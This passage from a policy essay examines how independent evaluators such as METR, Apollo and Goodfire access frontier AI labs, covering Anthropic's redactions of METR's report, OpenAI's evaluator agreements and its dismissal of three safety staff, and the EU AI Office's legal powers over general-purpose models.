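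METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a more thorough study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

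That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help Anthropic's competitors and perhaps make the technology more dangerous. But much like readers of Park's summary, readers of the redacted version had to trust someone who had seen the files. METR did at least list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second reader more valuable. Anthropic could give the full version to AISI or CAISI without helping a competitor.

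OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team the access its assessment needs, which is narrower than an employee's. METR, for example, will first examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

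Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over some of the most useful evidence, since employees often know which records to ask for and what those records leave out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

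Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. According to Mowshowitz, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for a company to independently assess a possible buyer.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close friends in the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR itself has disclosed strong social ties and an office building that it shares with some AI company staff. Gyges published his piece before METR's first embedded assessment. His conclusion is too sweeping, because METR told the public that most of its key evidence was missing, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason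 to hide. But he is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and better behavior on either side can't fix that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

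OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details.

The researchers give a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety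 ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press, and they wrote in a joint letter of 8 October that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, and a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed the new agreement about six weeks later, although with narrower access than Altman had promised.

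The dismissals matter for embedded evaluation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator depends on employees to explain what the records leave out, and employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. A law could do more, because an employee who answers a tax agency's formal demand is obeying the law, while one who answers METR has only the company's permission. ARI's plan would also protect whistleblowers who reported violations to the government.

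### The EU AI Office

The European Union already combines cooperation with legal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

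Before making a formal demand, the Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the company. Developers can also show compliance by following a code of practice. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. This approach is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which regulators try persuasion before moving to penalties.

The law grants access, so a developer can't end an inquiry by withdrawing an invitation. Public money pays for the Office's work, and the Commission decides what to publish within the limits of trade secrecy. The Office still draws on the same small pool of experts as everyone else, and METR gives it technical assistance.

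*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on their findings.

It is harder to tell whether the Office will use its powers against a company that resists. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, and four months is too short to tell whether companies are being deterred or the Office is reluctant to act. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that Europe has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act. A fine on an American developer could easily start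 a trade dispute, so the Office may hesitate for reasons other than sympathy for the company.

It is also unclear how far European rules will change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European regulators more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model, so a developer that follows them in Europe will probably follow them elsewhere, because separate versions cost money.

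The Act covers models that developers put on the European market. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, and the Office would probably have had no right to examine a model offered that way.
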